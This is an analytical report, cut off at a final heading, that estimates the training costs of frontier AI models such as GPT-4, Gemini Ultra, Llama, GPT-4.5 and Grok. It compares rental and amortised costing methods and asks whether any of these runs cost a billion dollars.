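Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and for years it rented them out but didn't sell them, so outsiders had no purchase price to amortise. Cottier and colleagues instead made a low and a high estimate of the cost per chip. For the TPU v4, the low estimate was about $2,200, which scales down the manufacturing cost of an H100 and leaves out Google's spending on design. The high estimate was about $12,100, the price of an Nvidia chip with similar performance, which includes Nvidia's profit. They took the geometric mean, an average suited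 to numbers that differ by a large factor, and got about $5,000.

The true cost could be less than half or more than twice that, and the hardware part of the amortised cost changes in proportion. Outsiders pay far more to rent TPUs from Google Cloud than Google pays to make them, which helps explain the large gap between the two published figures for Gemini Ultra. According to EconoTimes, Google began recording revenue from sales of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, which may lead to better evidence.

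### The case for each convention

Amortised cost is the best measure of the resources a run consumed, and Cottier and colleagues recommend it for the largest models wherever the information exists. It suits questions such as whether a model was worth training. But outsiders rarely know what a developer paid for its chips or how old they were. Cottier and colleagues estimate that their amortised figures are accurate only to within a factor of three or four for GPUs and five for TPUs. Book depreciation looks more precise but depends on management's choices. When Meta lengthened its depreciation schedule in January 2025, it lowered the book cost of every later run on the same servers.

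Cash paid is the easiest cost to define, and for a company that rents its chips, it is the same as rental cost. For an owner, it gives strange results. The company in the example spent $4 billion before training began and perhaps paid only for electricity during the run. If the purchase of the chips counted as the cost of the run, any run on a cluster of 25,000 chips would cost a billion dollars, however short it was. The purchase price is still the right number for estimating how much capital a developer needs to compete.

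The default test uses the price an outsider would pay because it treats every developer alike. But the company may never have been offered that price. A developer could hardly have rented 100,000 chips for 100 days at the going hourly price, and a company that buys its chips has in effect committed to them for years. The fairest price for an owned cluster is therefore what a large customer would have paid for the same chips on a contract of several years, which is close to the three-year prices that Cottier and colleagues used.

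Rental and amortised cost can be close when the rental price comes from a long-term contract, as with Microsoft and IREN, but they can differ by a factor of three or more when the price is short-term. Any comparison between the two methods Epoch AI used for Grok 4 therefore depends partly on the contract length behind the rental price.

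## What did GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the Llama models cost?

None of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 with a reasonable cost estimate cost close to a billion dollars to train. The standard estimates come from the yearly AI Index, published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, compared with $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and about $670 for the first Transformer, the 2017 model whose design nearly all later language models share.

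These are estimates of the rental cost of the final run, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI produced them for Stanford HAI, and Cottier and colleagues used the same estimates in their paper, so agreement between the two publications is not independent confirmation. The figures have hardly changed since the 2024 edition of the AI Index, which gave $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, according to Campus Technology's *Industry Leading Academia in AI Research* (2024). The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has no section on training costs, so the 2025 figures are the latest.

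### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept most details of its training secret. Several of the researchers who built it would not tell Fortune (2023) its size, its exact training data or the number of chips used. Later reports put the model at between 1 trillion and 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2024).

The one statement about cost came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked him whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. He said it had cost more. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* noted that he did not elaborate.

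Cottier and colleagues' estimates for the final run are both lower, at $78 million for rental and $40 million for amortised cost. They had only second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run, but their estimate that the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy indicates roughly how many chips they assumed. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, just before the H100 came out, so the best Nvidia chip available was the A100. An A100 cost about $15,000, or a little over $30,000 with its share of the servers and network, so $800 million would have bought a cluster of about 26,000 chips.

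The chips were nearly two years old when the run started. At that age, the amortisation formula gives about 70 cents per chip-hour, including electricity. An amortised cost of $40 million therefore corresponds to about 58 million A100-hours, or three months on the whole cluster. The $78 million rental estimate is for the same run, and dividing it by the same number of hours gives about $1.35 per chip-hour.

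The higher estimate for GPT-4 is probably closer to what OpenAI paid. Cottier and colleagues based it on Microsoft's cloud rates because OpenAI partnered with Microsoft. If OpenAI rented the chips, the amortised figure is closer to Microsoft's cost than to OpenAI's bill.

Altman's figure is higher than both, most likely because it covered more than the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the median raises the amortised hardware cost to about $90 million, and staff costs take the total past $100 million. At rental prices, the computing alone would cost about $170 million.

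It is also possible that Altman meant the final run and the estimates are too low. Within Cottier and colleagues' margin of error, GPT-4's amortised cost could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. They considered the chip-hours accurate only to within a factor of three, so the rental cost could be as high as about $230 million. Altman's remark is compatible with either method, so it doesn't show which is better.

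To cost a billion dollars at $1.35 per chip-hour, GPT-4 would have needed about 13 times as many chip-hours, or more than three years on 26,000 A100s. The A100 had been on the market for only 27 months when the run ended. The cluster could have been larger than reported, and Epoch AI's "speculative" label for GPT-4, with its uncertainty factor of 31, formally allows for a billion-dollar run. But "more than" $100 million would be a strange way to describe a billion, and Amodei's figure for the models on the market a year later was also around $100 million.

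The $800 million for hardware is the only GPT-4 figure near $1 billion, and the final training run used up about a twentieth of it.

### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google released Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in late 2023. The two estimates for this run are much further apart, at $192 million at rental prices and $30 million amortised.

Google's technical report, *Gemini*, describes training Ultra on "a large fleet" of the company's own TPU v4 chips, grouped into SuperPods of 4,096, across multiple data centres. It describes the run as a significant increase in scale over Google's previous flagship, PaLM 2, but does not disclose how many SuperPods Google used or how long the run took. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the missing figures from Gemini's scores on standard tests and guesses about the hardware.

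Working backward from the cost in the same way gives roughly the figures they settled on. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4 cost Google about $5,200, or about $10,400 including the server and network. For chips about two years old, the formula gives roughly 20 cents per chip-hour, including electricity. An amortised cost of $30 million then works out to about 140 million TPU-hours. Stanford HAI gives a training time of around 100 days, and completing those hours in that time would take about 58,000 chips, or 14 SuperPods.

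Renting those hours for $191 million works out at about $1.35 each, more than six times what it cost Google to use its own chips.

At least three inputs are therefore guesses: the number of chips, the length of the run and what a TPU costs Google. The third affects only the amortised figure. Cottier and colleagues' low and high estimates of the chip's cost would put the amortised cost of the run anywhere from about $14 million to about $68 million. The rental figure is nearly three times the higher amount.

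Errors in the chip count or the duration change both estimates proportionally. If Google had used 80,000 TPUs for six months, both well above the central estimates, the rental cost would be about $475 million. Under the default test, $192 million is the better estimate for Gemini Ultra. That figure is uncertain by a factor of about three, but it would have to be more than five times higher to reach a billion dollars. Google's own expense was probably far lower.

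### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the best documented of these runs. Meta published the training GPU-hours in the model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces. The 405B model took 30.84 million H100-hours, the 70B model took 7 million, and the 8B model took 1.46 million.

At $2 an hour, the 405B run cost $61.7 million, and all three models together cost about $79 million.

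Meta's figure for H100-hours can be checked against the model's design, training data and chip speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a dense design, which uses every parameter for every token, instead of a mixture of experts. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* reports that Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens and that each chip managed 380 to 430 trillion operations a second. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 24 to 28 million H100-hours at those speeds. Meta's figure is 11% to 26% higher, a difference that interruptions, training on longer texts and post-training could easily account for.

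The model card doesn't show how much of the total was post-training, or whether Meta included all of it. The amount was probably small, because Meta used a fairly simple procedure, training the model on good examples and on pairs of better and worse answers. It avoided more complex reinforcement learning because that tends to be less stable and harder to scale. If the card left out post-training entirely, adding the 8% share that the Allen Institute for AI reported for its Olmo 3 reasoning model would bring the cost to about $67 million.

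Stanford HAI's figure is higher, at $170 million, and the difference must come almost entirely from the price per H100-hour. At $2 an hour, $170 million would pay for 85 million H100-hours, nearly three times what Meta reported. Dividing $170 million by Meta's hours gives $5.51 an hour.

That price probably follows from Epoch AI's method, which uses a cloud company's three-year price from about two months before training began. Here, that was around the start of 2024, when H100s were scarce and the large cloud companies listed them at far more than $2 an hour. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI later considered plausible for 2024, Llama 3.1 405B cost $46 million to $93 million.

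The price of $2 an hour fits the default test better. The choice of price also changes the ranking of the models, because Llama 3.1 405B cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 at $5.51 an hour but less than GPT-4 at $2.

Nobody seems to have published an amortised estimate for this model, and Cottier and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2023. Their formula gives a cost, including electricity, of about $34 million if Meta paid $40,000 per chip with all related equipment, and about $46 million if it paid $55,000.

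The known number of hours rules out a cost of a billion dollars, because the price would have to be more than $32 per H100-hour. The highest price in any of the large contracts discussed above is $11.46, and at that price the run would have cost about $350 million.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Both are mixtures of experts with 17 billion active parameters, so they needed far less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model card gives 5 million H100-hours for pretraining Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. At $2 an hour, that comes to $10 million for Scout and just under $5 million for Maverick.

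Maverick was cheap partly because Meta trained it to imitate the outputs of a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Maverick's full cost could reasonably include some of Behemoth's, although the two were separate runs.

Meta was still training Behemoth when it announced the family, but it disclosed enough for an estimate. The model had 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion. Meta described a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens and a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, each managing 390 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The calculation is then:

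6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

At the speed Meta gave, this takes about 37 million GPU-hours, or seven weeks on the whole cluster. If the chips were H100s at $2 an hour, the cost was $74 million. Llama 3.1 405B took 11% to 26% more GPU-hours than calculated, and adding the same margin here raises the cost to between $82 million and $93 million. The formula for amortised cost gives $30 million to $40 million. Meta published no hours for Behemoth's post-training, which included large-scale reinforcement learning. But even if post-training used as much computing as pretraining, the total would be under $200 million.

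One published figure suggests a larger run. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index lists Behemoth and xAI's Grok 3 as examples of models that needed upward of 100 megawatts during training. The previous year's Index put Llama 3.1 405B at 25.3 megawatts. Behemoth's cluster had about twice as many chips as Llama 3.1 405B's, so it should have needed about 50 megawatts. Either the 100-megawatt figure fits Grok 3 better than Behemoth, or the estimate is based on more chips than Meta announced. At the same power per chip, 100 megawatts would supply about 65,000 H100s, and using them for four months at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $380 million. That is a high guess, since Meta's own description of Behemoth implies much less computing.

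Meta has never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but held it back after poor results in internal tests, and that members of the company's new superintelligence lab had discussed abandoning it. The run is still eligible under the default test, which doesn't require anyone to use the model, but it cost less than $100 million.

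### The distance to a billion dollars

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's amortised estimates and finds that the cost of the most expensive run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. From GPT-4's $40 million, that would be about $400 million. At the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues projected, the cost would have grown more than 18-fold over the same period.

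The last column of the table shows a billion dollars divided by the rental estimate. For the Llama models, the rental figures use a rate of $2 per H100-hour, and the amortised figures assume $40,000 per installed chip.

| Model | Evidence | Rental estimate | Amortised estimate | Multiple needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Second-hand reports of chips and duration; Altman's "more than" $100 million | $79 million | $40 million | 13 |
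| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Type of chip disclosed; number and duration guessed | $192 million | $30 million | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPU-hours published | $62 million ($170 million in the AI Index) | $34 million | 16 (6 at the AI Index figure) |
| Llama 4 Scout | Pretraining GPU-hours published | $10 million | $4 million | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Pretraining GPU-hours published | $5 million | $2 million | 210 |
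| Llama 4 Behemoth | Active parameters, tokens and chip speed disclosed | $74–93 million | $30–40 million | 11–14 |

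## Did GPT-4.5 come close to a billion dollars?

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably cost about $400 million to train, roughly twice the estimate for Gemini Ultra. The inputs to the GPT-4.5 estimate are uncertain enough that the true cost could have reached a billion dollars, but the chance is probably below 10%.

### The Orion project

OpenAI's internal name for the model was Orion. *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) cites two former employees who said OpenAI originally meant it to be GPT-5. The improvement over GPT-4 was smaller than the company had hoped, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025.

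The best-known cost figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 20 December 2024, which put the computing cost of a six-month run at about half a billion dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. The newspaper relied on public and private estimates of what such a run could cost, so the figure isn't a report of OpenAI's actual bill. It is still plausible, since $500 million would pay for about 57,000 H100s running for six months at $2 an hour each.

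Kahn also reports Altman's remark that runs for models of GPT-5's size or beyond could cost as much as $1 billion in rented computing. The remark doesn't necessarily describe this run, even though Orion was supposed to be GPT-5. OpenAI staff later explained that each whole number in the GPT series stands for roughly a hundredfold increase, and that they aimed for a tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. By that convention, a GPT-5-size run would be ten times larger than this one.

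OpenAI has disclosed very little about GPT‑4.5's training. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest model and mentions training on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but gives no cost, chip count or duration. OpenAI declined to discuss the model's size or training compute with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Quartz reported that Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive", but he may well have meant that it was expensive to run for customers. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 30 times its standard price for GPT-4o.

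### The estimate

Epoch AI estimated the cost from the number of chips, their price and the length of the training run. For each input, it gave a range, with a 10% chance that the true value is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 | Satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third party's estimate |
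| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 | Probable start in May 2024 and end in September |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3 | Industry prices of around $2 |
| Cost of the run | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion | Product of the three inputs |

Only the low and high inputs are Epoch AI's. The middle values are geometric means (the square root of low times high), and the costs in the last row were calculated from these inputs for this report. In the middle case, 63,000 chips running for 122 days use about 185 million H100-hours, which cost $390 million at $2.12 an hour. Using ordinary averages instead would give about $480 million.

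The same ranges imply about a 3% chance that the run cost at least a billion dollars, if the errors in the three inputs are independent and log-normal. Log-normal means that the logarithm follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. The standard deviations of the natural logarithms are 0.36 for chips, 0.24 for days and 0.27 for price. Adding their squares and taking the square root gives 0.51 for the cost. A billion dollars is about 2.55 times the middle estimate, and the natural logarithm of 2.55 is 0.94, or 1.85 standard deviations.

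On these assumptions, there is about a 3% chance that GPT-4.5 cost more than a billion dollars and an 80% chance that it cost between $205 million and $750 million.

### Checking the dates and the size

The dates fit other reports. On 28 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", though it did not name Orion. Tom's Hardware, relaying The Verge, reported that OpenAI researchers held a happy hour in September to celebrate the end of training. OpenAI disputed The Verge's reporting on Orion, but its statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024) concerned the release date. A run from May to September could have lasted from 93 to 152 days, depending on its exact start and end dates.

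OpenAI published a video discussion after the release. Deciphr AI's machine-made summary of it, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, quotes team members as saying that the project began about two years earlier and that they worked on it for a year before the run started. That would put the run's start in roughly the first half of 2024.

Scaling up from GPT-4o gives a check on the size of the run. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unveils its new GPT-4.5 large language model* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, that would have cost between $140 million and $700 million, with a geometric mean of about $310 million.

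Starting from GPT-4 gives a similar answer. The cost estimates for GPT-4 imply about 58 million A100-hours, and an H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. A training run with ten times GPT-4's compute would therefore take about 183 million H100-hours at the same utilisation, almost exactly the 185 million in the middle case. The agreement is partly luck, because the GPT-4 hours are uncertain by a factor of three.

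It's also unclear what OpenAI meant by ten times. The model's system card, which describes its safety testing, reports an improvement of more than 10x in "computational efficiency" over GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2025). If that figure combines extra computing with better methods, computing grew less than tenfold and the run was cheaper than these checks imply.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests a somewhat higher cost, slightly below the roughly $500 million it gives for Grok 4. It also uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in an illustration. It shows no calculation for either GPT-4.5 figure, so they add little to the estimate based on chips, days and price. If the middle estimate were $480 million instead of $390 million, the chance of a billion-dollar run would rise from 3% to between 7% and 8%.

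### Are the errors independent?

The three inputs come from different kinds of evidence, and a mistake in reading satellite images has no obvious connection with a mistake about rental prices. Errors in the number of chips and the length of the run could be related, however. If OpenAI trained a much larger model than outsiders believe, it probably used more chips and ran them for longer. But if the total amount of computing was about what outsiders believe, a larger cluster would have finished sooner, and the two errors would partly cancel out.

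| Assumption about the errors | Chance of passing $1 billion |
|---|---|
| More chips tend to mean fewer days (correlation of −0.5) | 1% |
| All three independent | 3% |
| Every pair moderately correlated (0.5) | 9% |
| All three perfectly correlated | 14% |
| Independent, but each range has only a 60% chance of containing the true value | 11% |

Perfect correlation is unrealistic, so 14% is close to an upper limit if Epoch AI's ranges are right. The last row is more worrying, because the ranges are partly judgement and people often make such ranges too narrow. A chance between 3% and 10% seems reasonable after allowing for some overconfidence and a little correlation.

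### What the ranges leave out

The number of chips is the input most likely to be too low. Epoch AI based its range on one site in Goodyear, Arizona, but Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying in the video that the computing "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI had to train across several clusters, which might have been separate buildings at Goodyear. In that case, the range may already cover them. If some were elsewhere, OpenAI could have used more than 100,000 chips. At the middle duration and price, the run would have needed about 161,000 chips to cost a billion dollars.

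A longer run is a less likely explanation. At $2.12 per chip per hour, 63,000 chips would have had to run for about 310 days to cost a billion dollars, and only 275 days passed between OpenAI's announcement in May and the release.

Epoch AI's dates may also leave out post-training, which probably continued after September. Post-training was probably cheap, though. OpenAI used supervised examples and human feedback, much as it had for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI estimates that most language models of that period used about a hundred times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training. Even if post-training had the same 8% share as it did for Olmo 3's reasoning model, the cost would rise only to about $425 million. Tom's Hardware also reports that OpenAI trained Orion partly on data generated by its o1 reasoning model. The default test leaves out the computing used to generate such data,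 and nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how much of the data there was.

The price is also uncertain, because OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft, its largest investor, on terms that neither company has published. Epoch AI's range covers market prices, and OpenAI's actual price could fall outside it. For 185 million hours to cost a billion dollars, OpenAI would have had to pay $5.41 an hour, far more than a customer of its size would normally have paid.

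It is, however, slightly less than the $5.51 an hour, probably a list price, behind Stanford HAI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. At $5.51 an hour, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.02 billion. A law that priced training at published cloud rates, as New York's original bill did, might have counted it as a billion-dollar run, although an average across all cloud companies could have been lower. The amortised cost is much lower. If the chips cost $40,000 each, including all related equipment, and had been on the market for about a year and a half, the formula gives a little under $200 million.

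### Should Orion's runs be added together?

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion. Each lasted several months, by Kahn's account, and the results disappointed researchers. Two runs would cost about $780 million at the middle estimate and $1 billion at the newspaper's figure. There is roughly a 30% chance that two runs of the size Epoch AI describes cost more than a billion dollars together, given that the same uncertainties apply to both.

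But the first run was probably smaller. TechSpot, summarising the same report, says the run went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a larger, full-scale run would take extremely long. That sounds like a test before the main attempt, and OpenAI staff said in the video that they had done "a number of very large de-risking runs". The team had also planned the project around a big new cluster, so it may not have had enough chips for an earlier run of the same size. If the first run was half as large as the final one, the two together cost about $590 million.

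Under the default test, the runs should not be added together, because they were separate computations. They would be added if OpenAI had started the later run from the parameters the earlier one produced, since both would then have contributed directly to GPT-4.5, but none of the reports describes this. The sum is still relevant to the cost of developing the model, and OpenAI's research and training budget of about $5 billion for 2024 could easily have covered it.

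### What would change the estimate

The number of chips accounts for about half of the uncertainty, and the price and the duration for roughly a quarter each. If OpenAI confirmed that it used 100,000 H100s throughout, the middle estimate would rise to $620 million and the chance of a billion-dollar run to 9%. Evidence of 150,000 chips across several sites would raise the estimate to $930 million and the chance to 42%. Learning that the run lasted 165 days, or that OpenAI paid $3 an hour per chip, would raise the chance only to about 8%.

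A published total of GPU-hours, like the ones Meta gives for its Llama models, would be better still, because it would replace both the chip count and the duration. At $3 an hour, a run of fewer than about 330 million H100-hours would cost less than a billion dollars.

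## Did Grok 3 or Grok 4 come close?

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, probably cost a little over $400 million to train, about the same as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, cost $490 million, but a fairly natural reading of xAI's own claims would put it at $800 million. xAI has been much more open than OpenAI about how many chips it owns, so the main uncertainty is how long it used those chips for each model.

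### Colossus

xAI trained both models at Colossus, a data centre in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It opened at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and Musk put the construction time at 122 days, as Fortune (2024) reported. xAI then doubled the number of chips, and R&D World gives the larger site's power as roughly 250 megawatts. By September 2025, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), Colossus had about 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and some 30,000 newer GB200s.

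These numbers set an upper limit on the computing time. The original 100,000 chips could have provided at most 403 million GPU-hours between the opening and Grok 3's launch in mid-February 2025. From then until xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, 200,000 chips could have provided at most another 682 million. The real totals must be lower, since xAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users.

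### Grok 3

Training Grok 3 reportedly took around 200 million GPU-hours, according to R&D World. Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributes the figure to xAI itself. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $400 million.

The figure is plausible. It corresponds to 83 days on 100,000 chips, about half the time between Colossus's opening and Grok 3's launch. At 30% to 40% utilisation, that gives 2.1 to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. But the figure is suspiciously round, and someone may have just multiplied 100,000 chips by 2,000 hours.

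xAI's other statements about Grok 3 are all multiples. Musk wrote that pretraining had used ten times the compute of Grok 2, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported. At the launch, xAI researchers said 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) also claims a factor of ten, but over "previous state-of-the-art models", which is a different comparison.

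One of these multiples probably led to the suggestion that Grok 3 cost a billion dollars. In an article on Stanford HAI's AI Index, Tom's Hardware gave an estimate of $107 million for Grok 2, noted the claimed tenfold increase, and wrote that Grok 3 could have cost $1 billion or more. But if Grok 3 took 200 million GPU-hours and Grok 2 a tenth of that, $107 million implies a price of $5.35 an hour. That is close to the $5.51, probably a list price, used in the AI Index's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. The billion-dollar figure therefore depends on a high hourly price, and at $2 an hour the same reasoning brings the estimate back to $400 million.

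The 200 million hours may not include all the post-training. xAI said it used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to The Information. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning took as many hours as Grok 3's pretraining, which is roughly what xAI implied, then Grok 3's reinforcement learning took about 20 million hours. Adding those hours would raise the cost of Grok 3 to $440 million.

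Training Grok 3 for 200 million chip-hours would have cost a billion dollars only at $5 per chip-hour. At $2, reaching a billion dollars would have taken 500 million chip-hours, more than the original 100,000 chips could have supplied before the launch.

### Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It calculates the cost in two ways and gets $490 million from both.

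It uses a 90% range of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour for the rental price, which gives a cost of $467 million to $541 million. Epoch AI used a much wider range for GPT-4.5, $1.50 to $3, which would give $369 million to $738 million for this run.

The other method is amortised cost, which adds electricity to depreciation based on how fast chips improve. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to between $25 million and $62 million. If it was about $39 million, near the middle of that range, depreciation comes to roughly $450 million, or $1.83 per H100-hour.

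Both methods start from the figure of 246 million GPU-hours, so their agreement isn't evidence that the figure is right. Depreciation depends on the number of chips and how long they ran, which is what GPU-hours measure. Epoch AI also calculated the electricity figure from those hours, not from a meter reading. If Grok 4 took 492 million hours instead, both methods would give $980 million and would still agree.

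The comparison does test the hourly price of a chip, but the agreement there depends on fast depreciation. At $1.83 an hour, a chip that costs $40,000 with its related equipment loses its whole value in two and a half years. If it lost that value over six years instead, depreciation would be about $187 million and the total about $226 million. Cottier and colleagues' formula gives nearly the same total for chips that had been on the market for two years when the run began.

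### What xAI said about reinforcement learning

The weakest part of the 246 million hour estimate is the assumed scale-up from Grok 3. There is little evidence for it besides several claims xAI's staff made at the Grok 4 launch, which are easy to confuse with one another.

*xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reported Musk's claim that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude at each step, making Grok 4 "100 times more training than Grok 2". This can't refer to total GPU-hours, because ten times Grok 3's 200 million is 2 billion. That would have kept 200,000 chips busy for 417 days, but Grok 4 launched only 142 days after Grok 3.

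The claim that Grok 4 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as Grok 3 is more believable, but xAI never published the amount for Grok 3. Co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed that Grok 4 had ten times more than any rival model, but rivals keep their amounts secret. Neither claim can therefore be converted into a number of hours.

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on the 200,000-chip cluster, which is the only claim that connects Grok 4 to a quantity outsiders can estimate. A chart at the launch showed the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord takes the chart as suggesting that the two had become equal.

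That would have been a remarkable jump. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek spent about 20% as much on reinforcement learning for its R1 reasoning model as on pretraining the base model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning, less than a thousandth of Grok 3's reported pretraining. The effect on cost would also be large. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning initially adds 1% to the cost of pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%, but once it costs as much as pretraining, the total is twice the cost of pretraining alone.

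Equal amounts of "compute" on a chart could be equal GPU-time or equal FLOP, and the difference matters because chips work less efficiently in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Using the middle of each range, the same number of operations takes about 2.3 times as many hours in reinforcement learning. xAI also claimed a sixfold gain in training efficiency. If its tenfold increase includes that gain, the hours spent on reinforcement learning grew by less than a factor of two from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

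The table shows how much depends on the reading. All rows except the first start from 200 million hours of pretraining.

| Assumption about Grok 4 | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Price at which it reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 246 million | $490 million | $4.07 |
| Reinforcement learning adds 20%, as for DeepSeek-R1 | 240 million | $480 million | $4.17 |
| Equal GPU-time for both stages | 400 million | $800 million | $2.50 |
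| Equal FLOP for both stages | 660 million | $1.3 billion | $1.52 |

Epoch AI's total of 246 million GPU-hours is hard to reconcile with both the 200 million reported for Grok 3 and the chart's suggestion that reinforcement learning used as much GPU-time as pretraining. Subtracting 200 million hours of pretraining leaves 46 million for reinforcement learning, less than ten days on the full cluster. Epoch AI either used a lower figure for Grok 3 or assumed much less reinforcement learning than the chart suggests, so its estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

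The equal-FLOP reading is the least likely. Reinforcement learning alone would have taken about 460 million chip-hours, two-thirds of what 200,000 chips could have supplied between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk also says, in the machine-made transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), that xAI was training its next foundation model by July.

### Does Grok 4's cost include Grok 3's pretraining?

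xAI probably built Grok 4 on the same pretrained model as Grok 3, or on a close relative. At the launch, one speaker described the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 as an increase in pretraining and the step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as an increase in reasoning. Musk later told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* describes as double the size of both earlier models. But Musk also said Grok 4 used "version six" of the company's foundation model, without saying which version Grok 3 had used. xAI could have done further pretraining in between.

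Under the default test, Grok 4's cost includes that pretraining because it directly produced the parameters from which reinforcement learning started, even if xAI completed it months earlier for Grok 3. Epoch AI doesn't divide its 246 million hours by stage, but its estimate scales up from Grok 3's resources, so it almost certainly includes pretraining.

If the two models share a base, adding Grok 3's $400 million to Grok 4's $490 million counts the pretraining twice, and xAI spent less than the $890 million sum on the two final runs. Subtracting Grok 3's cost from Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 leaves about $90 million for the training Grok 4 added. That added training would instead have cost $400 million if reinforcement learning took as much GPU-time as pretraining.

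### Other published figures

Epoch AI has not revised its $490 million estimate for Grok 4. Its Grok 4 page still gave that figure in late 2026, and *AI scaling*, a list of its work up to November 2026, shows no newer estimate. The roughly $500 million it gave in September 2025 is the same estimate rounded.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index estimates Grok 4's training emissions at 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, less than half of Epoch AI's 154,000, which might point to a smaller run. Epoch AI assumed that gas turbines powered the site and emitted 0.49 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 72,816 tons would correspond to about 149 gigawatt-hours and 118 million H100-hours, which would cost $236 million at $2 an hour. But a cleaner source of electricity would explain the gap equally well, so the emissions are weak evidence of how many H100-hours the run used.

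### What a billion dollars would take

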